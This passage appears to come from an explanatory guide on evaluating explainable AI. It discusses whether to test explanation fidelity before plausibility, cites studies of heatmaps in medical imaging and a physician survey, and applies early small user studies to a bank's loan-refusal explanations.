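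*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) recommends the opposite order, in which developers establish fidelity before they consider plausibility, because doctors tend to assume that an explanation is faithful. It tested 16 heatmap methods and found that none met doctors' requirements.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) goes further and advises against choosing explainers for their plausibility, because doing so makes explanations of wrong predictions more convincing. It suggests checking whether plausibility helps users recognize mistakes. If heatmaps overlap with the lesion by 60% when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, a strange heatmap is a useful warning. If the overlap is 60% in both cases, a sensible heatmap doesn't help the doctor decide whether to trust the prediction.

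People can understand a reason that surprises them, although Pinto and Paquette defend plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding because people make sense of an explanation by relating it to what they expect. Participants in the experiment by Lage and colleagues followed arbitrary rules about aliens, and a loan officer would easily understand that a model had refused someone because of a postcode. Plausibility is more useful for diagnosing problems once the team has established fidelity. If a faithful explanation looks wrong, the team should investigate the model.

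### Strict order or early studies with users

A strict order saves experts' time, but it can waste engineers' time if users don't want the explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. Heatmaps scored lower than no explanation, averaging 2.73 compared with 3.24 for understandability and 2.06 compared with 2.64 for speed. Participants preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, which averaged 4.18 for understandability.

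Such a survey doesn't require a finished system. One of the combinations Wagner and Schlippe tested, a box with a chatbot, had not yet appeared in published work. But good ratings can't replace the later tests. Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and half the participants trusted false diagnoses. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

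Mohseni and colleagues suggest starting with several small studies based on interviews and prototypes, then moving to larger studies with numerical measures. Small studies are good at finding common problems. If a problem affects one officer in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five officers will run into it. If it affects one in twenty, the chance is only 23%. An early study can therefore give a team good reason to abandon an idea, but it can't show that an explanation is safe to use.

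The officers in the early study should not take part in the final one. Mohseni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's first impressions of an explainable system affected how well they later worked with it. Officers who had seen a rough prototype might therefore judge the finished chart differently.

For the loan model, the bank could show five officers a paper version of the chart with some real refusals and ask what they would do next. They might say they would contact the applicant about missing documents and didn't need the scores. The bank could then build a list of missing documents instead of the chart, and start its fidelity tests with the list.
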